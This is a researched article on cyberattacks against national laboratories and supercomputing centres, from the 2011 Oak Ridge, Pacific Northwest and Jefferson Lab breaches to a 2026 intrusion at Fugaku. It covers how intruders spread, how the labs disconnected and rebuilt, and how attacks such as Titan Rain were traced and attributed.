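A laboratory of nearly 5,000 people disconnected from the internet after malware infected two office computers, because of the access one user had. Hartman's 2012 conference paper, *Protecting Accelerator Control Systems in the Face of Sophisticated Cyber Attacks*, explains that this employee had sufficient privileges on one of the infected computers and on others for the malware to spread between them.

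Jeff Smith, the laboratory's deputy director for operations, blamed a combination of an employee's click, the unpatched browser flaw, and a machine "operating with administrative privileges". He thought that removing any one of the three would have prevented the crisis (*Perfect storm for ORNL cyber attack*).

The laboratory had more control over administrative privileges than over whether employees clicked or whether the browser was patched. With more than 500 emails sent, somebody was nearly certain to click. No fix for the browser flaw was available, although the laboratory could have told employees to use another browser once the flaw was public. It could also have limited what one employee's account could do, since no technical obstacle prevented this.

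"Perfect storm" suggests bad luck, but how much bad luck it took depends on how many employees had broad administrative rights. If 1 percent had them and the malware infected two employees' computers at random, the chance that at least one of the two had such rights would be about 2 percent. If 20 percent had them, the chance would be 36 percent. So either Oak Ridge was quite unlucky, these rights were fairly common there, or the infections weren't random. They might not have been random because malware can often take over a computer more easily when its user is an administrator. The rights that let the malware spread may then also have helped it get in.

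### How one foothold turns into many

Malware generally runs with the rights of whoever is logged in. On an ordinary employee's computer, it can read that employee's files. If the employee is a technician who installs software across the laboratory, the malware can do the same without exploiting a second flaw, because other machines will usually accept instructions from an authorized account.

The usual remedy is to give technicians two accounts, one for email and browsing and one for administration. The administration account should cover only the machines that the technician looks after. If 20 technicians share 5,000 computers, each can have rights on only 250 of them. This makes it more awkward to cover for a sick colleague, which is one reason organisations end up giving every technician rights on every machine.

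Shared passwords cause a similar problem even when no technician makes a mistake. Organisations often set up new computers by copying a standard installation that includes a built-in administrator account. If every copy has the same password, an intruder who extracts it from one machine can use it on all the others. Management software can instead give each machine its own random password and change it after each use.

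Intruders can also wait for an administrator to log in to an infected computer to repair it. Logging in may leave the credentials for a more powerful account in the computer's memory, where the malware can collect them. Administrators should therefore never use their most powerful accounts on ordinary office machines.

The most valuable target is the central login server, which checks passwords for the whole organisation and controls what each user can access. Japan's space agency, JAXA, lost control of such a server in 2023. According to SC Media's *Cyberattack at Japan’s space agency confirmed*, an agency official said the intruders had very likely been able to see most of its information, although the government had found no evidence of a leak at that point.

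A former Washington Post employee told Krebs on Security (2013) that intruders took the usernames and passwords for the newspaper's entire network, and that the technical staff spent more than half of 2012 chasing infected computers and servers. Cleaning one machine does little to stop an intruder who has working passwords for the others.

### What segmentation protected at Oak Ridge

Hartman worked at the Spallation Neutron Source, an Oak Ridge accelerator that fires protons at a target to produce neutrons for studying materials. Its control network normally connected to the rest of the laboratory through a single firewall. Shortly after the laboratory detected the intrusion, staff physically disconnected the control network at the firewall.

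The accelerator kept running normally, with a one-megawatt beam and all its safety systems working. Other groups with their own network segments also had less trouble than the rest of the laboratory, where the attack badly disrupted central services such as email.

One drawback was that staff could monitor the accelerator only from its control room, and specialists couldn't log in from elsewhere to fix a fault. Hartman called this mostly an inconvenience over several weeks, but thought it would become a real problem if it lasted longer. Another was that people became more inclined to carry data in and out on memory sticks, which can also carry malware.

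This was a good test of how quickly the laboratory could cut off a network but a much weaker test of the firewall, since there is no public sign that the intruders tried to get through it. Hartman doubted that spies would want to, because accelerator physicists publish most of what they know about their machines. Malware that spread to the control network by accident could still have done harm, because many devices on such networks obey any computer that can connect to them, and staff often delay security updates that might interrupt an experiment.

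Oak Ridge's supercomputer, Jaguar, also seems to have been unaffected, as Threatpost reported. According to eWeek, the compromised system held non-sensitive data and a list of past and present projects, and had no connection to the supercomputers or to databases of classified or sensitive information. But eWeek described only one system, and the malware had become active on several servers. SC Media's report that the supercomputer was "untouched" is less useful because it described a 20-petaflop machine that was still unfinished.

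Nobody has publicly explained what protected Jaguar. It could have been the firewalls, a separate login system, or the laboratory disconnecting before the intruders had looked for a way in.

### Routes to a supercomputer

An intruder on the business network has several possible ways to reach a supercomputer, and different controls address them.

| Route | Main control |
|---|---|
| A researcher's stolen password | Phishing-resistant login |
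| A researcher's open session on an infected laptop | Short sessions, and alerts for unusual transfers |
| Login keys saved in a researcher's files | Keys that expire, and a second factor at the login machine |
| An administrator's office computer | A separate computer for administration, with no email or web browsing |
| A central login server shared with the business network | A separate login server and separate administrator accounts for research systems |
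| Storage that office computers can open directly | A dedicated transfer machine between the two |
| A forgotten connection that bypasses the firewall | One permitted crossing, and regular scans for others |
| A public web page that shows the supercomputer's status | A web server that receives the figures but can't open connections inward |

Intruders are hardest to stop when they take over a session where the user has already logged in, because no login system can block them. The laboratory can only limit what they do next. An ordinary researcher's account should give access only to that researcher's files and those of any shared projects, but an administrator's account could give access to everyone's, so a laboratory with limited money should protect its administrators' accounts first.

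Hartman recommended making direct logins to a control network "inconvenient by design". People who only need to check readings can use a read-only gateway. Specialists who need more access can log in through several machines in turn, with one-time passwords or two-factor login. The extra machines help only if each requires a new credential, since an intruder who has stolen a shared password can use it on all of them.

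Hartman also wanted a single connection between the restricted network and everything else, so that staff could keep all the access rules in one place and cut the connection in an emergency. The weakness is that somebody may add a second connection and forget about it. Hartman noted that such connections had let malware into the networks of electrical and nuclear power plants.

### Watching an intruder or expelling them at once

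When Oak Ridge's staff detected the intrusion on April 11, they decided to monitor it to find out what kind of attack it was. They disconnected four days later.

The argument for watching an intruder is that a partial clean-up can fail. If an intruder controls ten machines and the defenders know about two, cleaning those two alerts the intruder, who can switch to the other eight. Richard Bejtlich, then chief security officer of the security company Mandiant, told Zetter that Mandiant concentrated on finding every compromised machine and password and removing any hidden ways back in. Even after being expelled, the intruders usually launched a wave of new attempts.

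Intruders got into JAXA's systems several more times after the agency took countermeasures, the Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported in *JAXA Hit by Cyberattacks Even after Countermeasures*. It isn't clear whether these were new break-ins or the first intruders had never fully left.

Watching is also risky, because the intruder can go on stealing data and taking over machines, and may be watching the defenders as well. *The Secret War* (Piore, 2012) describes spies at an American oil company who obtained an administrator's password and intercepted messages to the computer help desk. When employees complained about being locked out, the spies unlocked their accounts and told them that the problem had been fixed. Bejtlich had earlier set up a separate network for General Electric's security team to prevent that kind of eavesdropping.

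Whether Oak Ridge was right to watch the malware depends on when it reached the other servers. If it was already there on April 11, cleaning the two known machines would have missed it, and watching let the laboratory see how far it had spread. If it reached them between April 11 and April 15, watching gave it time to spread. SC Media's report that the laboratory blocked the malware "when it activated" suggests that copies had been lying dormant, which fits the first possibility but doesn't rule out the second.

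Defenders generally learn more from watching an intruder who has been inside for a long time. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders went undiscovered for an average of 416 days, long enough to plant many ways back in. At Oak Ridge, the facts favoured expelling the intruders early. They had been inside for four days, the laboratory already knew about the email that let them in, and they had an account with rights on many machines, so they could spread fast.

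A laboratory can disconnect part of its network while it watches the intruder on the rest. The accelerator's staff cut off their network soon after the detection, apparently while the rest of the laboratory was still watching. It seems best to disconnect the most valuable systems first, then watch for a limited time on the parts where further damage would be tolerable. Somebody also needs the authority to end the watching immediately if the intruder gets a new privileged account or starts sending out large amounts of data.

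### Fugaku, where the intruders reached the supercomputing facility

In November 2026, the Japanese research institute RIKEN announced that intruders had broken into the systems used to operate Fugaku, its supercomputer in Kobe. Fugaku was the world's fastest in 2020, and researchers across Japan share it. The intruders came in through a public web page that showed whether Fugaku was running, so, unlike those at Oak Ridge, they didn't have to move from the office network.

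They used that page between November 10 and 13 to reach the internal operations network, according to 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026). There they took control of several servers and planted malicious programs on some of them. The science minister, Yoshihiro Seki, told reporters that they also stole keys giving administrator access to servers that make up Fugaku.

RIKEN at first listed a software flaw among the problems it had to fix. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) reported that by early December RIKEN had told a government committee that the cause was a combination of settings. If so, patching would not have prevented the breach. Each setting may have looked harmless by itself, which would make such a mistake hard to find by checking them one at a time.

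RIKEN spent less time watching than Oak Ridge had. RIKEN and its maintenance contractor noticed suspicious traffic on November 12 and confirmed the intrusion at 4:33 p.m. the next day. They isolated the entry point about five and a half hours later and shut Fugaku down at 4:30 a.m. on November 14. But RIKEN didn't email its users until the afternoon of November 15, almost 48 hours after confirming the breach.

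That delay mattered because researchers often work on several supercomputers and keep the keys for logging in to the others in their home directories, their personal storage on each machine. The intruders took 430 of these keys from Fugaku, and 233 of them had no passphrase, so anyone with the file could try it immediately (日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026)). The other 197 required a passphrase, which an intruder might be able to guess.

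RIKEN could cancel the stolen keys to Fugaku, but not those to other institutions' machines, which only those institutions could cancel. 神戸新聞's *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026) reported that the intruders used some of the stolen credentials to connect to outside systems. RIKEN has not named those systems. 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026) reported that Kyoto University turned on multi-factor login for its own supercomputer the day the breach became public, so that a stolen key would no longer be enough to log in.

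RIKEN is also treating the names, addresses and phone numbers of 4,222 Fugaku users as leaked in the breach. The names and email addresses of up to 375 users of a second supercomputer, built for AI research, may have leaked too. The stolen material may include research files, although RIKEN said in its first announcement that it had no specific evidence that research results had leaked.

Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, said that investigators needed to check whether RIKEN had properly separated its important internal systems from those open to the internet. RIKEN has since made separating its public services from its management network a condition for restarting Fugaku, which was still offline in early December.

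A firewall between office computers and research systems, like the one that protected Oak Ridge's accelerator, would have made little difference at Fugaku. Laboratories also need to separate the parts of a supercomputing centre from one another, especially public web pages, users' storage and the servers administrators use to run the machine.

### Whether intruders have reached a US supercomputer

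No public record shows a state-linked intrusion at a US national laboratory reaching a supercomputer. In 2007, Oak Ridge officials denied that intruders had reached one, and press reports in 2011 described the laboratory's supercomputers as unaffected. The Council on Foreign Relations lists China as the suspected sponsor of the 2011 breach, though the laboratory said at the time that it didn't know the source.

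This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both sets of Oak Ridge assurances came before investigators had finished. The FBI and its partner agencies did not disclose how far the Chinese group QTFY got inside three laboratories in 2024. Hartman also cites logs that the security company McAfee recovered from a server used by intruders. The logs showed intrusions at an unnamed national laboratory that began by July 2006 and lasted at least three months, but the systems involved were not publicly identified.

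An intruder using a researcher's stolen password would also be hard to notice, because the activity would look like a real user opening permitted files in the supercomputer's records. The intruders at Fugaku took over servers and planted programs, which gave the defenders more to find. Someone who only copied one research group's results might have left nothing that looked like a break-in.

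## Disconnecting and rebuilding a laboratory network

When an intruder controls an administrator's account, cleaning one machine at a time may not work, and a laboratory may have to disconnect from the internet and rebuild its network. Oak Ridge disconnected in April 2011. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the Thomas Jefferson accelerator laboratory did the same less than three months later, just before the Fourth of July weekend. Staff at both later described the breaches with unusual frankness, and many of Jefferson's notices to its employees during the recovery are public.

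### Two intrusions at Pacific Northwest

Pacific Northwest had two groups of intruders at once, its chief information officer, Jerry Johnson, said in a talk reported in *7 Lessons* (Foley, 2011). One group exploited a flaw in a public web server and altered the server to infect visitors' computers, including those of laboratory employees. The group then scouted the network from the infected computers for weeks.

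The other group sent phishing emails to a business partner that shared network services with the laboratory. The attackers obtained a privileged account and took over the root domain controller, the central login server that the two organisations shared. When they tried to give accounts more rights, an alarm alerted the security team. Within hours, on July 1, the laboratory decided to disconnect.

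Foley did not name the partner. Battelle, which runs the laboratory, also came under attack on July 1, but a spokeswoman would not say whether the attacks were connected, according to Route Fifty's *Cyberattacks take two Energy labs offline* (2011).

The web server held only public information, so government standards classed it as "low impact" and required only minimal security, according to Dark Reading's *Attack On PNNL Started At Public Web Servers*. The rating depends on how much harm someone could do by reading, changing or blocking access to what the server holds. Reading a public web page harms nobody, and tampering can easily seem to mean only a defaced home page.

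But employees' browsers also ran code that the server sent them. The intruders added a zero-day exploit for Adobe Flash, a browser add-on for video and animation that was common at the time. An employee who opened the page could pick up a malicious program that ran behind the firewall with the employee's access rights. The server was valuable to the intruders because employees visited it, so the rating should also have considered who connected to it and what it could send them.

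### Johnson's seven lessons

Johnson drew seven lessons from the breach, according to Dark Reading. The facts support some of them better than others.

1. Defend in layers and protect the data itself. The intruders got past a well-defended perimeter, so this is sound. Encrypting files helps less than it might seem to, though, because an intruder can use the account of someone allowed to open them.
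2. Remove old, little-used technology. The web server ran Adobe ColdFusion, which the laboratory used little and so watched less closely. Removing it would have closed one way in, but the group that came through the partner didn't need it.
3. Monitor the network around the clock. Nobody noticed weeks of scouting, which suggests that the laboratory also needed to look for different things. Jefferson is better evidence for this lesson, because intruders copied data there in the early morning and staff detected the attack only later that morning.
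4. Keep a forensics team. On July 11 the laboratory saw no sign that anyone had compromised information from its unclassified networks, but days later it reported "minimal exfiltration" of non-sensitive documents, according to Route Fifty's *Two weeks after breach, Energy lab back online* (2011). Without an investigation, the first statement might have stood.
5. Put a senior project manager on the response team. This is sensible with tens of thousands of devices on the network, but there is little public evidence of how much difference it made.
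6. Call for help early. Pacific Northwest already helped other agencies respond to breaches, and it applied lessons from Oak Ridge, which Battelle also managed. Nothing published shows that more outside help would have shortened the outage.
7. Plan how staff will communicate in an emergency. The facts support this one best, because disconnecting cut off employees' email and voicemail. Johnson advised sharing mobile numbers and alternative email addresses beforehand.

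None of the seven lessons deals directly with sharing a central login server with another organisation, although the second group got in that way. Jefferson's staff came closer to drawing this lesson.

### Five weeks inside Jefferson

*Jefferson Lab Cyber Security Event* (Morris and Kowalski, 2012) dates the first break-in to May 24, when intruders compromised two public web servers. The intruders explored for five weeks. On June 28 they gained administrative control of the laboratory's Windows domain, the group of computers that shared a central login system. They copied data out early in the morning of June 29 or 30.

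Staff detected the attack on the morning of June 30, a day before Pacific Northwest found its own. They disconnected in three steps:

1. That morning, they blocked internet access for every area with sensitive information.
2. Later that day, they blocked everything except email and incoming traffic.
3. On the afternoon of July 1, after learning about Pacific Northwest, they blocked all internet access except email and limited access to some research clusters.

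Morris and Kowalski concluded that firewalls and network segmentation had worked, but that the laboratory also needed to segment Windows and its login systems. A firewall between two departments controls which connections can cross, but if computers in both departments accept the same administrators, it usually has to let login traffic through. An intruder with an administrator's account can then cross the same way. Giving each department its own login server and administrators removes this route, but adds servers to maintain and accounts to manage.

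### Running an accelerator without the internet

Jefferson's accelerator had its own network inside the laboratory's, run by a separate team. Before the breach, the network blocked most connections from the internet but let its computers connect to anything outside. McGuckin writes in *Review of Cyber-Security Event on Jefferson Lab's Accelerator Network* that the layered layout had encouraged an attitude that the main laboratory would handle all security. That left the accelerator exposed if intruders took over the main network.

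On July 1, staff blocked all internet access from the accelerator network and allowed only limited connections to the rest of the laboratory. On July 6, they restored indirect access. Accelerator employees could log in to a machine elsewhere in the laboratory and open a browser there, so malware on an accelerator computer had no direct way to contact its operators.

The team at first planned never to restore direct outside access, but this "quickly proved untenable", McGuckin wrote. Computers could not get security updates, which left known flaws unfixed. Developers could not reach the outside resources they used for joint work, and too many existing systems depended on the internet.

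The team instead set up a proxy, a server that fetches web pages for other machines, and limited it to a list of approved sites. The rest of the laboratory also used a restricted proxy for a few days. Roy Whitney, Jefferson's chief information officer, asked staff to suggest additions only if they were "mission critical" (*Network Status 7/13 ~6:00 am*, 2011). An approved list blocks most of the internet, but it can't protect against an approved site that intruders have altered. At Pacific Northwest, the infected site was the laboratory's own, which almost any such list would have included.

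The accelerator team also moved its Windows desktops to a separate network and set up read-only gateways for people elsewhere who needed the accelerator's readings. Connections from outside the laboratory now required two-factor login. The team also removed one administrative account's ability to run any command without a password. That account had been used mainly to copy files between parts of the network.

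### Who can order a disconnection

Jefferson blocked off its sensitive areas on the morning it detected the attack, and Pacific Northwest disconnected within hours, while Oak Ridge had waited four days. According to its Office of Inspector General, the Department of Energy had replaced its detailed incident manual in May 2011 with a more general order that lacked a structured process for responding to attacks on several sites at once.

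In SANS NewsBites' *Volume XIII* (2011), Stephen Northcutt praised DOE's policy makers for their courage and compared disconnecting to stopping the bleeding in first aid. The comparison fits a theft in progress better than a completed one. At Jefferson, intruders had copied data before anyone noticed them, so disconnecting could only prevent further theft.

A laboratory should let its staff order small disconnections more freely than large ones, because an unnecessary block on one area causes only an hour or two of inconvenience. An analyst on duty could isolate a single computer, and the security manager on call could block a sensitive area. The director or a deputy, reachable at any hour, would decide whether to disconnect the whole site. The laboratory should also write down in advance what justifies a full disconnection. Losing control of the central login system, which happened at both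 laboratories, would probably qualify.

### What has to keep running

Jefferson kept much more running than Pacific Northwest did. The attack did not affect its safety and physical security systems, and most computer services still worked on site. Email stayed on because it was a stand-alone service, an arrangement that Morris and Kowalski recommended. Staff set up connections to banks and other services as the business office needed them, and used the guest network and portable media to fetch data from outside.

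Jefferson Lab was about to close a call for proposals from outside scientists when it disconnected its network, so it extended the deadline to July 5 (Whitney, 2011, *Network Status 7/1*). When the submission page took longer than expected to restore, Whitney told scientists they could send proposals by email.

The research clusters, which simulated the force that binds quarks together, also kept accepting work. A later Jefferson cluster ranked 364th in the TOP500 in 2013 (Philpott, 2013, *JLab TOP500*). The research clusters shut down on July 6, but Whitney blamed a thunderstorm that had knocked out the power twice.

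Before a breach, a laboratory should list the services that must keep running during a disconnection, find out what each depends on, and test whether they work without the internet. Payroll, for example, may need the login server, a time-recording website and a connection to a bank. In 2011 the Inspector General found that one DOE site had neither a disaster recovery plan nor an analysis of what a disruption would do.

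### Keeping the evidence

Rebuilding a computer destroys any evidence on it that investigators have not copied. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory investigated the breach and reinstalled systems over the same weekend, so investigators and repair staff may have needed the same machines.

Turning off a computer erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's programs, passwords and open connections. On July 1, Jefferson Lab asked employees to turn off all non-essential computers before they left. This kept any malware on them from running over the long weekend, but investigators would have lost whatever was in memory on machines they hadn't yet examined.

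When a computer seems compromised, it is better to disconnect it from the network but leave it on, then copy its memory, and then its disk. Staff can turn off the computers that don't seem compromised. They should also save the firewall and login records where the intruders can't reach them, because those records may be the only evidence of what left the network. Staff at two DOE sites told the Inspector General that they had built their own forensics teams because they expected to respond faster than headquarters could.

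### What to rebuild first

The central login server comes first, because an intruder who controls it can get back into every machine that trusts it. Jefferson's recovery suggests this order:

1. Build a new login server, and remove administrative rights that people don't need. Whitney (2011), in *Network Status 7/7 ~4pm*, told employees that they would all lose such rights on their desktops.
2. Rebuild the compromised servers with current operating systems.
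3. Replace the system that issues digital certificates, then reissue the smart cards that depend on it. Jefferson asked employees to collect new cards in person.
4. Change every password.
5. Find and rebuild the compromised desktops.

Staff have to wait for the new login server before changing their passwords, because intruders who still control the old server may be able to capture any new passwords. On July 7, Whitney told staff not to change their passwords until they received instructions.

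Jefferson could move fast because it had already planned security improvements meant to take a year and a half, which staff compressed into five to eight days. Extra quality checks and then the thunderstorm still delayed the switch to the new Windows system from July 5 to July 7. A laboratory without such a plan would have to design a new network while its old one was down.

### When to reconnect

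Greg Koller, a spokesman for Pacific Northwest, said the laboratory would restore remote services once it could add the right patches and "guarantee we are not vulnerable to further attacks of this nature", according to Route Fifty's *Energy lab still offline in wake of July 1 attack* (2011). No laboratory can guarantee this, because the next attack may use another unknown flaw.

Jefferson made reconnection depend on password changes, which it could check. On July 9, Whitney announced that connections would return at 3 p.m. on July 11 if enough people had changed their passwords by then, or a day later if not. The laboratory suspended the accounts of anyone who missed the deadline.

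Staff then reconnected the network in stages. Whitney restored webmail on July 11 and planned to restore remote login that evening. Limited web browsing followed on July 12, and general browsing was planned for July 15. Working in stages lets staff watch for the intruders' return while there is little traffic to search, and lets them delay the riskiest connections longest. On July 29, Jefferson Lab (2011) was still withholding remote access to control systems until it upgraded them, which it expected to do during a planned six-month shutdown.

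### How long it took and what it cost

The three laboratories that disconnected in 2011 were without general internet access for about two weeks each.

| Organisation | Disconnected | Email | General internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | April 15 | Back after 4 days | Back after 16 days |
| Pacific Northwest | July 1 | Internal back after 4 days, external after 5 | Back after 13 days |
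| Jefferson | July 1 | Mostly stayed on | Back after about 14 days |
| Battelle | July 1 | Back after about 4 days | Back after about 4 days |

Johnson attributed Pacific Northwest's long recovery to the size and complexity of its network. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jefferson took about as long to recover with 720 full-time employees, compared with Pacific Northwest's 4,900. Some of the work, such as replacing and testing a login server, probably takes a similar time at any laboratory.

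The public can easily misjudge how far a recovery has gone. Route Fifty reported on July 11 that Jefferson had restored its internet services the week before, when employees still couldn't browse the web normally from their desks. Morris and Kowalski noted that the press considers a laboratory up if its website works, so they advised restoring the website early.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Unclassified Cyber Security Program* (2011) estimated that recent attacks had cost over $2 million at three of four affected sites. It did not name the sites or explain what the estimate included, but the figure probably leaves out most of the lost working time. Pacific Northwest's budget of about $1 billion a year comes to roughly $4 million per working day. If the outage made employees 10 percent less productive over nine working days, it would have cost $3.6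 million at that laboratory alone. However, Koller said the holiday had reduced the disruption because many people were away.

Even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of the 2004 Los Alamos stand-down, which halted most of that laboratory's work. Jefferson's employees could still work on site.

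## Tracing intruders and attributing the attack

Rebuilding a network can remove intruders without showing who they were or what they stole from other organisations. Shawn Carpenter, who monitored Sandia's networks for intrusions, tried to find out by following one group through other people's computers. He found stolen military files, gave his findings to the Army and the FBI, and lost his job. US investigators called the campaign Titan Rain. The public evidence doesn't establish that a particular unit of the Chinese army was responsible, though later accounts often say so.

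### From Lockheed Martin to Guangdong

In September 2003, Carpenter helped investigate a break-in at Lockheed Martin, the defence company whose subsidiary ran Sandia. A very similar attack hit Sandia several months later, according to Time magazine, which published the fullest account of the case. Carpenter compared notes with a contact in Army cyberintelligence and began to suspect that one group was attacking military bases and contractors across the country.

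The dates are not entirely clear. FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007) reports, citing court records, that Carpenter first detected attacks on Sandia in 2002. Computerwoche's *Reverse hacker describes ordeal* dates the breach he investigated to May 2004. Sandia may have had several intrusions that later accounts combined.

In 10 to 30 minutes, the intruders compressed as many files as they could and sent them to a computer in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan, and from there to mainland China. They then erased their traces and left behind a small program that would let them return.

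Carpenter followed the same route, working from home between 2 a.m. and dawn. On a server in South Korea he found hundreds of pages about NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The pages were marked as export-controlled and as Lockheed Martin's property. He also copied files, including flight-planning software, that the intruders had taken from Redstone Arsenal, an Army base in Alabama.

Carpenter traced the intruders to three routers in Guangdong, a province in southern China. He put code on the main router that emailed him each time the router made a connection, and he received almost 23,000 messages in two weeks. He estimated that each router served six to ten workstations.

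None of the files Carpenter described came from Sandia, and nobody has said publicly which of its systems the intruders entered. But he told Computerwoche that in earlier cases he had recovered stolen Sandia password files. The credentials in those files might have given intruders access to other machines.

### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Carpenter began sharing his findings with Army contacts in 2004. Military intelligence officers weren't allowed to work with US civilians, so in October the Army passed him to the FBI. He says he was a confidential informant for the next five months. Sandia fired him in January 2005 for insubordination and for using its information outside the laboratory.

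Carpenter argued he had tried to go through Sandia first, and testified that his supervisors told him to concern himself only with Sandia. He said hacking back was a normal part of his job, and that he had described it in reports to Sandia's managers and to DOE. In a March 2004 memo that Carpenter gave to Time, Sandia told analysts to think like "World Class Hackers" and retrieve the tools attackers had used.

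Sandia said Carpenter had stepped over clear boundaries in a national security setting. Its lawyers told the jury that the laboratory had worried he might be doing something illegal, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Verdicts* (2007). This worry was reasonable, since the FBI was investigating him while it used his information, although the US Attorney decided not to prosecute. An employee of a nuclear weapons laboratory caught inside Chinese computers could also have caused a diplomatic incident.

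In February 2007, a New Mexico jury awarded Carpenter $4.3 million in punitive damages and about $388,000 for lost pay, counselling and emotional distress. The punitive damages alone were more than double the $2 million his lawyers had requested, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Hacker Gets $4 Million* (2007). Jurors were upset that Sandia had no adequate policies on hacking and had made no record of the meetings before his firing until afterwards. In one of those meetings, Sandia's counterintelligence chief, Bruce Held, had told Carpenter that he would have "decapitated" an employee who did what Carpenter did. Held admitted using the word and apologised in court.

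Juror Elizabeth Bornholdt, who voted against holding Sandia liable, thought Carpenter had not done all he could to get permission before going to outsiders. Sandia said it was considering an appeal.

The jury found that the firing violated a public policy in favour of reporting stolen security information to federal officials, according to Associated Press' *Jury awards fired Sandia analyst $4.3 million* (2007). The award doesn't prove that Carpenter was right to hack back, although his lawyer, Thad Guyer, said it did. An employee can be right to report stolen documents even if he broke the law to find them.

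Some parts of the story have much better support than others:

| Claim | Public support |
|---|---|
| The FBI used Carpenter's information | A letter from the FBI's counterintelligence chief to a Senate investigator |
| Intruders broke into Redstone Arsenal and NASA | Documents that Time obtained |
| Sandia knew he had hacked back before | Reports that, by his account, the jury saw |
| Sandia gave him no way to warn other victims | His account; he says two managers withdrew earlier testimony that they had offered one |
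| The trail ended at three routers in Guangdong | His account |
| Six to ten workstations used each router | His estimate |

### What each kind of evidence can show

An internet address is usually the first clue to who is behind an intrusion, but it identifies a machine rather than a person. Intruders send their traffic through relays, computers they have rented or hacked, so the victim sees only the last relay's address.

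Investigators can sometimes find the address of a machine hidden behind a relay. *HTran and the Advanced Persistent Threat* (Stewart, 2011) describes a control server that answered a connection with a garbled error message. The message came from HTran, a relay program that could reveal the hidden machine's address when it failed to connect to that machine. Stewart traced several families of malware to a few networks in Beijing and Shanghai, according to eWeek's *Malware Behind RSA Breach, Other Attacks Traced Back to Chinese Networks* (2011). But a hidden machine can itself be a relay, and some intruders plant misleading evidence. *Cyber Incidents Attributed to China* (Saporito and Lewis, 2013) lists a phishing campaign against Japanese journalists that used a server in the Chinese city of Jinan set up to look Korean.

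Investigators can use an intruder's tools to link one intrusion to another, as Carpenter linked the similar attacks on Lockheed Martin and Sandia. Tools are weaker evidence of who was responsible, because groups share them. A Chinese hacker wrote HTran, but anyone with a copy could run it. A program is better evidence if investigators have seen only one group use it, at least until another group copies it.

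Working hours can suggest where intruders live. In a campaign against oil companies that began in 2009, all the identified thefts took place on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Beijing time, as Saporito and Lewis note. The Titan Rain hours are less helpful. According to *Inside the Chinese Hack Attack* (Thornburgh, 2005), the group scanned four military sites one night in November 2004, from 10:23 p.m. to 4:46 a.m. Pacific time. That was 2:23 p.m. to 8:46 p.m. in China, which could be a late shift, and 9:23 a.m. to 3:46 p.m. in Moscow, which looks more like an ordinary working day. But there is no other reason to suspect Russia, and a scanning program can run unattended.

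The choice of targets can suggest a motive, but several governments may want the same files. A victim also sees only the attacks on itself. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research company Gartner, made this point about Titan Rain in InternetNews' *China Sites Said Behind U.S. Network Attacks*. The Defense Department didn't share information with other organisations, so it would have struggled to tell whether the attackers had singled it out.

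Human sources can say who gave the orders, which technical evidence rarely shows, but their claims are the hardest to check. Saporito and Lewis cite an intelligence official who said investigators had traced attacks to a desk in a Chinese army office building, but outsiders have only the official's word for this. Leaked State Department cables from 2009 named a Chinese army unit in another case. The cables show what US officials believed, but may not explain why they believed it.

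A vague attribution doesn't always mean that the evidence was weak, because security companies sometimes avoid naming the suspected attacker for commercial reasons. Breached.Company's *Shadow Campaigns* summarises a February 2026 Reuters report that executives at Palo Alto Networks had removed China from a report on a hacking campaign because they feared retaliation.

### Shady RAT and the captured server

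Intruders use a control server to send instructions to the computers they have infected. In 2011 the security company McAfee gained access to one that a group had used for about five years. Dmitri Alperovitch's *Revealed* (2011), McAfee's report on what it called Operation Shady RAT, explains how the group worked. A phishing email planted a program on a victim's computer, and the program then connected to the control server and read instructions hidden in the code of a web page.

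McAfee identified 71 victims from the server's logs but didn't name most of them. One was the DOE laboratory that Hartman mentioned, which McAfee listed as compromised for three months from July 2006. The start date is uncertain because the logs began in mid-2006. Four of the seven intrusions listed for that year start in July, so some of them had probably begun earlier. The end date is uncertain too, because the logs were incomplete and the intruders could have switched to another server.

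McAfee did not report what the group took from the laboratory. Alperovitch did not know whether most victims had understood how serious the intrusion was or had simply cleaned the infected machine. The South Korean server that Carpenter found was more useful in one respect, because it held the stolen files, which showed whom the intruders had robbed.

Logs can also point to the wrong victim. McAfee first counted 72 victims, but later decided that a Korean government agency was most likely not one of them. One server also probably shows only part of a campaign. Alperovitch told reporters that other servers likely existed and that there could be thousands of targets, according to eWeek's *Huge Shady RAT Cyber-Attack Likely Targeted 'Thousands' More Victims*. The larger number was a guess, and some people in the industry accused McAfee of fear-mongering, according to Infosecurity Magazine's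 *You Dirty, Shady RAT*.

Even with the server, McAfee didn't say who ran the operation. Alperovitch thought a state was potentially responsible, partly because the group had broken into Olympic committees around the time of the 2008 Beijing Games, and the committees' files offered little profit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Shady RAT* reports that other experts suspected China. The intruders had used HTran to hide their location, according to LinuxSecurity's *Operation Shady RAT*, but so had many other groups.

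### From China, or by the Chinese state?

Even if Carpenter was right about the three routers, investigators would need to show that the people using them were in China and worked for the government. Workstations behind the routers would help show that the users were in China, but wouldn't prove that they worked for the government, because criminals and private companies use workstations too.

US officials told The Washington Post (2005) that intruders had used Chinese websites to breach hundreds of unclassified networks. One official familiar with the investigation, quoted in AFP's *Chinese Websites Are Used To Attack US Government Computers* (2005), couldn't say whether the breaches were a Chinese government campaign or the work of "just a bunch of disconnected hackers". China called the accusations groundless. An analyst at a defence contractor told Time that the campaign was probably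 state-sponsored because it was so long and well organised, but that this was hard to prove. Guyer declined to say whether the attacks on Sandia from China were state-sponsored.

State sponsorship is still the most likely explanation for Titan Rain. The intruders kept going for years and took large amounts of military and aerospace data, which a government could use more easily than a criminal could sell. But the evidence could fit a group that works for a private company with government customers as well as it would fit an army unit. QTFY, which attacked three laboratories in 2024, is a group of that kind.

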